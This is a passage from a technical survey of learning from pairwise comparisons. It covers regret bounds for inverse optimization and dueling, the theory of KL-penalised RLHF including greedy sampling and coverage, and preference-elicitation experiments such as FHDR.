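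Part of this improvement comes from the scale of the weights. If 1,000 equal weights sum to 1, each is 0.001 and the vector has length 0.032. Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the regret by 32. For a $w^*$ of length 1, the bound is therefore of order $s\ln d$, where $s$ is the sum of the weights. The same order holds for weights of either sign if $s$ is the sum of their absolute values.

This makes it a bound for sparse objectives. If $k$ attributes matter equally and the others don't matter at all, each of the $k$ weights has size $1/\sqrt k$, so $s=\sqrt k$. The learner doesn't need to know $k$ or which attributes matter. For 1,000 attributes, the two orders compare as follows:

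| Attributes that matter | Size of each weight | $\sqrt k\,\ln(d+1)$ | $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 31 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 69 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 218 | 32 |

Sakaue does not specify the constants in his bounds, so the table shows only roughly where sparsity starts to help. If we ignore the constants, a sparsity assumption helps when at most about 20 of the 1,000 attributes matter.

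### Measuring the set of possible objectives

The simplex and the ball are two cases of one theorem, in which the *width* of the set of possible objectives replaces $\sqrt d$. To define the width of a set $\mathcal K$, Sakaue considers random vectors $Z$ with mean zero that satisfy $\mathbb E\,e^{|\langle v,Z\rangle|}\le2$ for every $v$ of length at most 1. This condition keeps $Z$ from being large in any one direction, except with exponentially small probability. The width is the largest value that

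$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_{w\in\mathcal K}\langle Z,w\rangle\Big]$$

can take for any such $Z$. It measures how far the set extends, on average, in a random direction.

On the ball, the maximum is the length of $Z$, to which all $d$ coordinates contribute, so the width is of order $\sqrt d$. On the simplex, the best $w$ puts all its weight on the largest coordinate of $Z$, which is about $\ln d$ when the coordinates have exponential tails. For $d=1{,}000$, Sakaue's upper bounds on the width are $\sqrt{2d}\approx 45$ for the ball and $\ln(2d)\approx 7.6$ for the simplex. An example where $Z$ has independent Laplace coordinates shows that the widths are at least 11 and 1.7.

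The more familiar Gaussian width, which uses normally distributed coordinates, is only of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$ on the simplex. This is too small, because Sakaue proves a lower bound of order $\ln d$ for online convex optimization over that set.

The width also captures prior knowledge about individual attributes:

| Possible objectives | Order of the width | For $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | $d$ | 1,000 |
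| Unit ball | $\sqrt d$ | 32 |
| Weight $i$ between $-1/i$ and $1/i$ | $\sum_i 1/i$ | 7.5 |
| Simplex | $\ln(d+1)$ | 6.9 |
| Ellipsoid with half-axes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/i^2}$ | 1.3 |

The ellipsoid's width stays below 2 however many attributes it has, so adding attributes that can matter only a little costs almost nothing.

With error-free choices, the regret is at most a constant times $GW$, where $W$ is the width and $G$ is the greatest distance between two options on a menu. On the unit ball, $G$ is at most 2. If a map service scores routes from 0 to 1 on each of 1,000 attributes, $G$ can be as large as 32, which cancels much of the benefit of a small width. If the chooser's picks fall short of the best options by a total of $D$, the bound on observed regret becomes $O(GW+\sqrt{GWD})$. With $D=1{,}000$ and options in the unit ball, this is about 90 on the simplex and 209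 on the ball, ignoring constants.

To benefit from the simplex, the learner has to start with temporary penalties on each weight. With 1,000 attributes, it adds ten per weight, which together make the weight about 2,000 times as hard to move as the permanent penalty alone does. It removes them one at a time as the estimated weight passes 1/1,024, 1/512 and so on up to 1/2, so it adjusts small weights cautiously and larger ones more freely, much like a method that updates weights by multiplying them.

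### Comparisons that span few directions

Routes can have 1,000 scores each and still differ in only a few ways. Let $r$ be the number of independent directions spanned by the differences between the routes the driver takes and the routes the learner recommends. Cai and colleagues prove that a version of their algorithm has regret of at most $84r$ when the driver's choices are error-free. The algorithm does not need $r$ as an input.

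Most of the original proof adapts to small $r$ without changes. The estimate starts at zero, and both the estimate and the metric change only within the span of the replies, so the trace potential can fall by at most $r$ instead of $d$. But the original step size is of order $1/d$, so the estimate moves slowly even if every reply is the same.

The adaptive version starts with a guess of $r=1$ and uses steps suited to that guess. Whenever the replies since the last restart span as many directions as the current guess, it doubles the guess and restarts with a new metric and an estimate of zero. The guesses add up to at most $4r$, so the bound is about four times what it would be if $r$ were known.

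With 1,000 attributes and $r=10$, the bound is 840, compared with 20,785 for the original algorithm. However, Gupta and colleagues' later algorithm guarantees a regret of at most 403 for 1,000 attributes without any assumption about $r$. The restarts also work with that algorithm, because its estimate stays within the span of the replies and the trace in its proof can fall by at most $r$. If its step size uses the current guess instead of $d$, the bounds for all the restarts add up to at most about $62\sqrt r$, which is 195 for $r=10$.

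### Menus with exchange structure

Finite regret was shown earlier for menus on which swaps reveal the order of the weights. Oki and Sakaue study *M-convex* menus, whose options are vectors of whole numbers. Whenever option $x$ has more of attribute $i$ than option $y$, there must be an attribute $j$ of which $x$ has less than $y$, such that moving one unit from $i$ to $j$ in $x$, and one unit from $j$ to $i$ in $y$, gives two options that are also on the menu. The menu of all ways to choose three films from ten satisfies this condition, and so does the menu of all spanning trees of a network. Each film or network link has its own weight in these examples, so $d$ is the number of films or links.

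On an M-convex menu, an option is best exactly when no single swap improves it. The learner therefore needs only the order of the weights, and it makes at most $d(d-1)/2$ mistakes while learning that order. When a choice reveals an ordering, the learner records it as an arrow in a graph, then picks any weights consistent with all the arrows.

The learner can do better by using the centroid of all the weights between 0 and 1 that agree with the arrows. Each mistake then removes at least 37 percent of the remaining volume. The region always contains every weight vector with the same order as $w^*$, and these make up $1/d!$ of the original cube, so the number of mistakes is at most

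$$\frac{\ln(d!)}{\ln\frac{e}{e-1}} .$$

This is 32 mistakes instead of 45 with ten items, and about 12,900 instead of 499,500 with 1,000 items. Computing the exact centroid is intractable in general, but a randomised method can approximate it in polynomial time.

This count gives their regret bound of order $d\log d$ when the loss per round is at most a constant. Under the same scaling, Oki and Sakaue prove a lower bound of order $d$ for M-convex menus. For regret in the unit ball, this lower bound is now weaker than Gupta and colleagues' bound for arbitrary menus, but it also bounds the number of wrong recommendations from below.

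The learner can also use the graph to detect some of the chooser's errors. If the choices imply both that film 2 beats film 3 and that film 3 beats film 2, at least one choice was wrong, and the learner erases all the arrows and restarts. With $C$ wrong choices there are at most $C$ restarts, so the regret is of order $(C+1)d\log d$, and the learner doesn't need to know $C$. This version assumes that no two weights are equal, because a tie can produce a contradiction without an error. If the chooser errs at a fixed rate, $C$ and the bound both grow with the number of rounds, so the method suits only occasional errors.

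### Options with whole-number scores

*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) drops the exchange structure but still requires whole-number scores within fixed ranges and a single best option on every menu. These conditions guarantee a *margin* γ, meaning that some weight vector ranks the driver's choice at least γ above every other candidate on every menu. The learner doesn't need to know this vector, which can differ from $w^*$.

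The paper applies the online Newton step, which changes its estimate only after a mistake. If $L$ is the greatest distance between the driver's choice and another option and the possible objectives fill the unit ball, the regret is at most

$$2L\Big(1+2d\ln\big(2+\tfrac{4L}{\gamma}\big)\Big).$$

The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, but it does depend on the margin $\gamma$, which can be exponentially small in $d$. For ten attributes that each score 0 or 1, the paper guarantees only $\gamma\ge6\times10^{-8}$. The bound is still only about 2,400, because it depends on the logarithm of $\gamma$. The regret bound for a gradient-descent method in the same paper depends on $1/\gamma$ directly and is 1.3 billion. The bound on the number of mistakes also contains $1/\gamma$, and even for the online Newton step it is 39 billion. On the same menus, Gupta and colleagues' algorithm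 has regret of at most 64, but no comparable limit on mistakes.

M-convex menus have much larger margins. If ten weights are evenly spaced and ranked in the same order as those of $w^*$, every harmful swap loses at least the gap between neighbouring weights, which is 0.11 on the unit ball. The regret is then of order $Ld\log(dL)$, and the learner does not need to compute a centroid.

### When value is not a weighted sum

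*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), by Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, gives the example of fitting a hearing aid. The wearer can say which of two settings sounds better, but too much treble can be as bad as too little, so no fixed weight on treble describes the wearer's preferences. A weaker assumption is that the loss $f(x)$ from a setting $x$ is *convex*, curving upwards like a bowl. The learner picks two settings and finds out which has the lower loss.

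If the two settings are close together, the answer gives the sign of the slope of $f$ between them. In the linear problem, the answer always shows which side of a plane $w^*$ lies on, but the sign of a slope doesn't locate the best setting in the same way. For example, suppose the loss is $(a-b)^2+0.1(a+b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the bass and treble measured from the best setting. At $a=-1$ and $b=-2$, a little more bass makes the sound worse because it increases the imbalance between bass and treble, even though the best setting has more bass.

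The learner would not have this problem if it saw the full direction of steepest descent. For any convex $f$, the best setting lies on the downhill side of the plane at right angles to that direction, so the direction is a legal reply in the cutting-plane game. Cai and colleagues use this to bound the total excess loss over any number of rounds by $11dLR$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$ and $R$ is the greatest possible distance from the starting point to the best setting. The learner never sees a value of $f$ or the size of a slope. Gupta and colleagues' strategy for the game lowers the bound to about $6.4\sqrt d\,LR$.

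The linear problem has much lower regret for the same reason. In every round, the difference between the route taken and the route recommended gives all $d$ coordinates of such a direction. All the answers also concern the same $w^*$, whereas the slope of a convex function changes as the learner moves.

### Searching with one bit at a time

Jamieson and colleagues search along one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. If answers are error-free, the learner narrows down the best point on the line much as in bisection, then picks another coordinate. If answers can be wrong, the learner repeats each comparison until it is confident of the result.

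Another method picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, compares $x+\delta u$ with $x-\delta u$ for a small distance $\delta$, and moves towards the better one. A random direction is usually almost at right angles to the direction of steepest descent, so a single answer gives little information about that direction. The average of these moves points in the direction of steepest descent, but its length is only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ times that of a single step, or 2.5 percent with 1,000 attributes. With that many attributes, it takes $\pi d/2$ answers at the same point, or about 1,570, before the sum of the moves points within about 45 degrees of steepest descent.

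Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) analyse a method of this kind in *Dueling Convex Optimization*. To see how its cost depends on $d$, suppose that the slope of $f$ changes by at most β per unit of distance and that answers are error-free. As long as the loss is more than ε above the minimum, the best point lies at least $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}$ away in the downhill direction. With a suitable step size, each move then reduces the squared distance to the best point by at least $4\varepsilon/(\pi d\beta)$ on average. From a starting distance $R$, the learner therefore needs about

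$$\frac{\pi d\,\beta R^2}{4\varepsilon}$$

comparisons to get within ε. For $\beta=R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 785 comparisons with ten attributes and 78,500 with 1,000.

### Unreliable and changing comparisons

Comparing nearby points works less well if answers become less reliable as the losses get closer. Jamieson and colleagues analyse strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. When the probability of a right answer exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the gap between the losses, as it does for small gaps under Bradley–Terry, any method's final point has a worst-case excess loss of at least order $\sqrt{d/T}$ after $T$ comparisons. Their coordinate search achieves $d\sqrt{d/T}$, up to logarithms.

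The proof of the lower bound places the minimum at one of exponentially many corners of a small cube. As with linear values, a learner can't identify the right corner from $T$ answers when the gaps are about $\sqrt{d/T}$. By convexity, the objective at the average of the points a learner tries is no higher than the average of the objective over those points. The result therefore also gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ on regret, the same order as for linear values with two options.

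Scoring each setting with a noisy number instead of comparing two settings wouldn't improve the dependence on $T$. Noisy measurements of the slope would, reducing the error to order $1/T$ for strongly convex losses. The main disadvantage of comparisons is therefore that they don't reveal the slope in all directions, rather than that their answers are binary.

Yue and Joachims's method doesn't need strong convexity. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, and the error rate that Jamieson and colleagues report for it adds a factor of $\sqrt d$. This rate comes from a trade-off in choosing δ, the distance between the compared points. If slopes and distances are of order 1, the comparisons add at most order $\delta T$ to the regret. A small δ makes the answers close to coin tosses, and the noise in the estimated slopes adds order $d\sqrt T/\delta$. The two terms balance at $\delta=\sqrt d/T^{1/4}$.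 The bound is informative only after about $d^2$ rounds, which is a million for 1,000 attributes.

Error-free answers have a disadvantage when the loss function changes from round to round, because they show which choice has the lower loss but not by how much. Suppose the learner chooses a number between −1 and 1, and two thirds of the rounds favour lower numbers while one third favour higher ones, in random order. If all the slopes have size 1, the best fixed choice is −1. If the slopes that favour lower numbers have size 0.1 instead, the best fixed choice is 1. Error-free comparisons look the same in both cases, so in one of them every learner's loss exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at least 0.29 per round on average. Saha, Koren and Mansour also prove an impossibility result for changing losses.

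Bradley–Terry answers do differ between the two cases, because the chooser errs more often when the slope is shallow. When two losses are close, the average answer is proportional to their difference. The trade-off in choosing δ therefore also applies when the losses change, and it gives regret of order $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ in long enough games.

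## Theory for training language models on comparisons

So far the learner has only tried to find the options the chooser values most. When developers train a language model on comparisons, they usually also penalise it for moving away from its starting point, the reference policy. With this penalty, regret can grow like log T instead of √T when people answer like Bradley–Terry choosers. But this regret measures a different loss, and the bounds contain factors that become very large when the penalty is as weak as it usually is.

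### A reward with a penalty

In the standard model, prompts come from a fixed distribution. The language model is a *policy* π that gives each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(a|x)$. People compare pairs of answers and follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward $r(x,a)$ between 0 and 1. The developer wants the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[r(x,a)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

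where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and KL is the relative entropy, averaged over prompts. A small η keeps the policy close to the reference, and a large η lets it pursue reward more freely. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(a|x)=\frac{\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{\eta r(x,a)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. The best policy gives the better answer 73 percent of the time if η is 1 and 99.995 percent of the time if η is 10.

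A language model usually can't sample from this policy exactly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers (Cho and Sun, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*). Developers approximate the policy with reinforcement learning or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The regret bounds below assume exact sampling, so they exclude any loss from the approximation.

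### Why small errors cost so little

Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ into $J$ shows that any policy π falls short of the best one by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)/\eta$. Suppose the learner uses the policy that would be best if its estimate $\hat r$ were correct. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives its loss on a single prompt as

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat r})=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'}(\hat r-r),$$

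where $\pi'$ is the best policy for some reward between $\hat r$ and $r$. The loss is therefore of the order of the squared error in the reward.

With two answers and an error of $e$ in the estimated gap, the variance is at most $e^2/4$ and the loss at most $\eta e^2/8$. For an error of 0.1 and η = 1, this is 0.00125. Without the penalty, the same error could make the learner always give the worse answer and lose up to 0.1. An unpenalised learner switches completely from one answer to the other when the estimated gap changes sign. With the penalty, the probabilities change smoothly, and a small change near the optimum causes almost no loss.

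After $t$ comparisons, a model with $d$ fitted weights has an average squared error of order $d/t$ on pairs similar to those used to fit it. The loss at comparison $t$ is then of order $\eta d/t$. Since $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1T$ is about $\ln T$, the total loss over $T$ comparisons is of order $\eta d\ln T$.

The near-ties that force a regret of order $\sqrt{dT}$ in duels add little loss under the penalised objective. In that construction, the gap between the options is $\sqrt{d/(2T)}$, and a learner that treats them as equal for all $T$ rounds has a total penalised loss of at most $\eta d/16$. With 100 attributes, a million rounds and $\eta = 1$, this upper bound is 6.25, while the lower bound on regret without the penalty is 1,768.

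### Greedy sampling

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that makes no deliberate effort to explore (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws one answer from its current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. The learner refits the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
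4. It adopts the policy that would be best for the fitted reward.

The dueling-bandit algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty because otherwise a few unlucky comparisons could make them stop choosing a good option. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy prevents this by keeping the probability of each answer at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability.

Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows logarithmically with $T$. Apart from a factor that depends on η, their bound is of order $D\ln(NT)$, where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $D$ is their *eluder dimension*.

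### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension measures how often new comparisons can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Take two candidate rewards, and let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the gaps they predict for the $i$-th pair of answers. The surprise in round $t$ is

$$U_t^2=\max_{\text{two candidates}}\frac{\Delta_t^2}{\lambda+\sum_{i<t}\Delta_i^2}$$

for a small constant λ. It is large if two candidates that nearly agree on all earlier pairs disagree on the new one. The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of $\min(1,U_t^2)$ over any sequence of $T$ pairs.

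Suppose the reward has one weight between −1 and 1, and every pair differs by 1 on that attribute. With λ = 4, the surprises are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to 5.2 after 100 rounds. With 100 weights and 100 pairs for each, the total is 519. For linear rewards, the eluder dimension is of order $d\ln T$, by the same elliptical potential argument as in duels. For a linear head, $d$ is again the width of the feature layer.

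For other classes, the eluder dimension can be far larger than $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and 1,001 candidate rewards. One candidate gives every answer 0, and each of the others gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to the rest. Comparing each answer with a baseline known to be worth 0 can produce 1,000 full surprises, although $\ln N$ is only 6.9. For a reward model whose layers are all trained, computing the eluder dimension would require searching over every pair of weight settings and every sequence of answers, which nobody could do for a large network.

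### A bound without the eluder dimension

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) bounds the loss of the same greedy learner without using the eluder dimension, so a large eluder dimension doesn't have to mean a large loss. The learner may predict wrongly on an answer that comes up once in a million prompts, but that error adds almost nothing to the average loss.

The proof uses the fact that the penalty keeps all the learner's policies similar. Any two of them give an answer probabilities that differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. The squared error under the policy $\pi'$ in the loss formula is therefore at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the squared error on the pairs from any earlier round. Maximum likelihood keeps the sum of those earlier errors to order $\ln(NT)$, so their average by round $t$ is of order $\ln(NT)/t$. Adding up the rounds gives regret of order

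$$\eta\,e^{2\eta}\,\ln T\,\ln(NT).$$

For linear rewards, a grid of $N$ candidates fine enough for $T$ rounds has $\ln N$ of order $d\ln T$. The new bound is then of order $d(\ln T)^2$, compared with $d^2(\ln T)^2$ for the version with the eluder dimension. It relies on prompts from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover the adversarial menus of earlier sections.

The quantity $\ln N$ is easier to determine than the eluder dimension. A network with a billion trainable 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ settings, so $\ln N$ is at most about 11 billion. But this number is too large for the guarantee to be useful for a deployed reward model.

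### How weak the penalty can be

Wu and colleagues' theorem gives the factor for Bradley–Terry choices as $e^\eta$. Wang and colleagues follow the factor through the proof and find $\eta e^{2\eta}$, the same as in their own bound. The table shows the effect for two answers that the reference policy gives equally often and whose rewards differ by 1.

| η | Best policy gives the worse answer | Reward it loses over 10,000 rounds | $e^{2\eta}$ |
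|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 3,775 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2,689 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 474 | 403 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.5 | 485 million |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set $1/\eta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so $\eta$ is between 10 and 100. Even at $\eta = 10$, with rewards that differ by at most 1, the guarantee for greedy sampling is useless for any realistic number of comparisons. On the unit-ball scale, where values can differ by 2, the factor is $e^{4\eta}$.

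Optimistic algorithms, which add a bonus for uncertainty, avoid the exponential factor. Wang and colleagues give one with regret of order $\eta D$, up to logarithmic factors. For linear rewards, this bound is smaller than the greedy one once $e^{2\eta}$ exceeds about $d$, which happens at an $\eta$ of about 4 with 4,096 features. However, the algorithm has to compute the uncertainty for each possible answer, which is hard for anything but a linear head.

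Small simulations give mixed evidence on how large η must be before greedy sampling stops being the better choice. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, where the learner saw scores instead of comparisons, greedy sampling had lower regret than an optimistic algorithm when η was small or moderate, and higher regret when η was large. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, which used comparisons and η = 1, greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. Neither simulation varied the number of features.

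### What the logarithm leaves out

The third column of the table shows a loss that penalised regret does not count. Even the best policy under the penalty keeps giving some worse answers, so the lost reward grows in proportion to $T$. A developer may accept this loss because the penalty also protects against errors in the reward model. But logarithmic regret is the wrong guarantee for anyone who cares only about the chooser's value, because it does not limit this loss.

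Weakening the penalty as $T$ grows makes the regret bound grow as $\sqrt T$ again. If the reference policy gives $K$ answers equally often, the total reward lost is at most the penalised regret plus $T\ln K/\eta$. For an optimistic algorithm with linear rewards, the penalised regret is of order $\eta d^2$, up to logarithms. The two terms balance when $\eta$ is about $\sqrt T/d$, which gives a total of order $d\sqrt T$, as in duels.

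The greedy learner's regret also omits the reference policy's answer, which people see in every round alongside the current policy's. In the two-answer example with η = 1, the reference policy falls short of the best one by 0.12 per round. Counting both answers, as the theory of duels does, would therefore add 1,200 to the regret over 10,000 rounds.

### Other penalties and cyclic preferences

In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), Wu, Shi and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm achieves logarithmic regret for a broad family of penalties, not just the usual one. The algorithm compares answers from the current policy with answers from the previous one, so counting the regret of both answers would only about double the total.

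Their bound includes a constant that depends on the penalty. For the usual penalty, the constant is 1. For *forward* KL, which averages over the reference policy's answers instead of the learner's, it is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. Suppose η is 2, one answer has a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. If the reference policy gives the rewarded answer once in a million times, the optimal policy gives it half the time, so the constant is about 500,000.

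No reward function can represent cyclic preferences, which Saha and Krishnamurthy allow in duels. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) model them in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, where the probability that one answer beats another depends on $\phi_1^\top\Theta\phi_2$. The vectors $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the answers' features, and $\Theta$ is an unknown matrix with $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$. With two features, three answers whose feature vectors are 120 degrees apart can form a cycle in which each beats the next 85 percent of the time.

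Since there may be no best answer, the learner looks for a policy that no opponent can beat on average, taking the penalties into account. Its regret in a round, $X$, is the amount by which its policy falls below an even score against the strongest opponent. When a policy plays itself, the score is even under any Θ, so an estimation error of size $E$ matters only if the opponent's policy differs from the learner's. Any strongly convex penalty limits that difference to order $\sqrt{\eta X}$. This gives $X\lesssim E\sqrt{\eta X}+E^2$, so the regret is of order $(\eta+1)E^2$, which is quadratic in $E$ as before.

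The resulting bound is of order

$$\frac{\eta\,d^4(\ln T)^2}{C_{\min}},$$

apart from a factor for the saturation constant. The matrix has about $d^2$ entries to estimate. One factor of $d^2$ comes from the uncertainty about them, and the other from the number of directions in which the learner can still be surprised. $C_{\min}$ measures how well an exploration policy covers the least-covered feature direction, and it is at most $1/d$. A developer could estimate it from a sample of answers, but for 4,096 features the bound is then at least $10^{18}$, even before the logarithms. In return, Lee and colleagues avoid the exponential factor in η. For cyclic preferences and η = 1, this factor is about 8,100 in Wu and colleagues' original analysis and 20 in Wang and colleagues' version.

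### Learning from a fixed dataset

Many developers collect comparisons once and then train on them. Suppose the dataset has $n$ pairs, and let $V$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the feature differences $z$ in those pairs. Let $V'$ be the same average for the pairs on which the developer needs good predictions. Apart from a factor for the slope of the logistic curve, the expected squared error on the new pairs is

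$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(V'V^{-1})}{n}.$$

If the new pairs resemble the old ones, the squared error shrinks like $d/n$. With the penalty, the loss is of the order of the squared error, so it shrinks at the same rate. Without the penalty, the guaranteed loss shrinks only like $\sqrt{d/n}$.

If the new pairs differ from the old ones, the error can be larger by a factor called *coverage*. Kim and colleagues define it as the smallest $C$ for which the variance of the target policy's features is at most $C$ times the variance in the data, in every direction. Suppose 1 percent of the answers in the dataset contain a joke, but half of the target policy's answers do. The variance of this feature is 0.0099 in the data and 0.25 under the target policy, so $C$ is about 25, and the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons to learn how much people like jokes. The general bound on the error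 is of order $Cd/n$.

Wu and colleagues instead define coverage by the probabilities of whole answers. Whether or not the reward is linear, they show that $6\eta e^{2\eta+1}C\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised value with probability $1-\delta$. With $C=1$, meaning the data come from the reference policy, the factor multiplying $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon$ is about 120 for $\eta=1$ and 79 billion for $\eta=10$.

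New comparisons between the current policy's own answers, called *on-policy* data, can improve coverage. Once the learner has some evidence that people like jokes, its answers contain more of them, and the next batch reveals more about their value. Kim and colleagues prove that a fixed dataset may need order $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to find the weights to within ε. On-policy DPO needs only about the larger of

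$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C\ln\frac R\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ limits how far the weights can move the policy from the reference. With $C=10{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 46,000 comparisons instead of a million.

These numbers omit factors of $d$, which weaken the result for large models. For Euclidean error, the guarantee for on-policy training has a factor of at least $d^2$, while the lower bound for fixed datasets has a factor of $d$. The proof therefore shows an advantage for on-policy training only if $C$ is larger than about $dR^2$ and the required accuracy is high. It also assumes that the new labels come from the chooser whose preferences matter. If an AI system supplies them, the policy learns that system's preferences.

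Developers can count the features and measure how much they vary in the data, but they can't measure coverage before training because it depends on the target policy. Kim and colleagues also propose mixing on-policy answers with a fixed set designed to cover all feature directions. This takes two rounds and on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, whatever the coverage. But designing the set requires computing the features of every possible answer to every prompt, which is impossible for open-ended text.

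### Predicting choices without recovering the weights

The formula for the squared error also explains why a reward model can predict choices well while its weights are wrong. The prediction error on pairs like those in the training data is $d/n$, however correlated the features are. The squared error in the weights is $\operatorname{tr}(V^{-1})/n$, which grows without bound as the features approach perfect correlation.

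Suppose longer answers in the dataset almost always cite more sources. After scaling, length and source count have a variance of 1 in the direction where they rise together and 0.0001 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. With 10,000 comparisons, the squared prediction error is about 0.0002, but the squared error in the weights is about 1. The learner can accurately estimate the combined value of length and sources but not how much each contributes. If the trained policy starts to write long answers without sources, the reward estimates for those answers become unreliable.

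Even unlimited error-free comparisons may not be enough to determine the objective. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1 on two attributes. The choices then reveal only the signs of the two weights and which of them is larger. The weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.995) produce the same choice on every pair, although they point 31 degrees apart. A learner that could construct its own answers could distinguish them by offering more of one attribute against less of the other. Bradley–Terry errors would also help, because the two sets of weights produce different choice frequencies. Given one answer with only the first attribute and another with only the second, the chooser would prefer the latter 55 percent of the time under (0.6, 0.8) and 71 percent under (0.1, 0.995).

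Features that describe only the prompt don't affect comparisons, so they needn't count towards $d$. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces $d$ with the *identifiable dimension* $d_C$, the number of independent directions that remain after subtracting each prompt's average features. If 1,000 of 4,096 features depend only on the prompt, $d_C$ is at most 3,096. Developers can estimate $d_C$ from a sample of answers. The paper's theorem covers fitting differences between numerical scores, so it doesn't directly give a rate for binary choices.

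### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

All the guarantees here assume that the true reward or preference function is among the candidates. When no reward fits the data, the Bradley–Terry fit still converges. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that its limit minimises the average relative entropy between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

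The fit can therefore depend heavily on which pairs the developer collects. The table shows this for the cycle in which each answer beats the next 85 percent of the time.

| Preference | True probability | Fit with equal numbers of each pair | Fit with eight times as many A–B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 85% | 50% | 79% |
| B over C | 85% | 50% | 34% |
| C over A | 85% | 50% | 34% |

With equal numbers of each pair, the three answers get the same reward. With more A–B pairs, A gets the highest reward, although people prefer C to A. Collecting more B–C pairs instead would give B the highest reward. More data wouldn't correct the ranking, because the error comes from the model and the mix of pairs.

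A reward model can fit its data perfectly without measuring quality. Suppose a developer independently draws preferred answers from a strong model and rejected answers from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model then fits the data exactly. Its reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of giving that answer to the weak model's. An answer that the strong model gives 10 percent of the time and the weak model 1 percent gets a reward of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, regardless of its quality.

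## Experiments with simulated choosers, people and language models

In theorems about regret, every bad recommendation the learner makes while it learns adds to the total. Most experiments instead measure how good the final recommendation is, or count the questions the learner needed to find the best option. These results can still show how the difficulty of learning grows with $d$, but only if the experimenters vary $d$ and keep the rest of the task the same.

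### Finding the few attributes that matter

Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, consider databases in which every house or car has dozens or hundreds of attributes and each buyer cares about only a few of them. Their method, FHDR, has three phases:

1. It splits the attributes into blocks of at most seven. For each block, it shows the buyer two real options, described only by the attributes in that block. The buyer either picks one or says that none of these attributes matters, and in the second case FHDR drops the whole block.
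2. It tests smaller groups of the surviving attributes. When a group contains a relevant attribute, it keeps halving the group until it has isolated that attribute.
3. It compares options on the relevant attributes alone until it can prove that one option is the buyer's favourite.

In simulations with 100,000 options, 100 attributes and buyers who made no errors, FHDR needed 29 questions when two attributes were relevant and 42 when five were. UtilityApprox, an older method that estimates every weight from comparisons of made-up options, needed about 1,100 questions each time. On real data about 4,790 basketball players' seasons, with 104 attributes, FHDR needed 30 to 40 questions and UtilityApprox needed 1,149.

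Part of this gap comes from the rules of the comparison. UtilityApprox stops only when its total remaining uncertainty about the attribute weights falls below one billionth, while FHDR stops as soon as it has found the favourite. FHDR's buyer can also reply that none of the attributes matters, which can rule out seven attributes at once. A chooser facing an ordinary menu of two can't give that reply.

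Liao and colleagues also varied $d$. The baseline needed 91 questions for 10 attributes and 5,989 for 500, so the number of questions is roughly proportional to $d$, at 9 to 12 per attribute. FHDR's number of questions grew much more slowly, although its first phase is also linear in $d$ because it asks one question per block of seven attributes. The table gives the maximum number of questions for the first two phases with up to five relevant attributes, calculated from the paper's formulas. The third column gives the maximum for the halving method without the cap of seven attributes per question.

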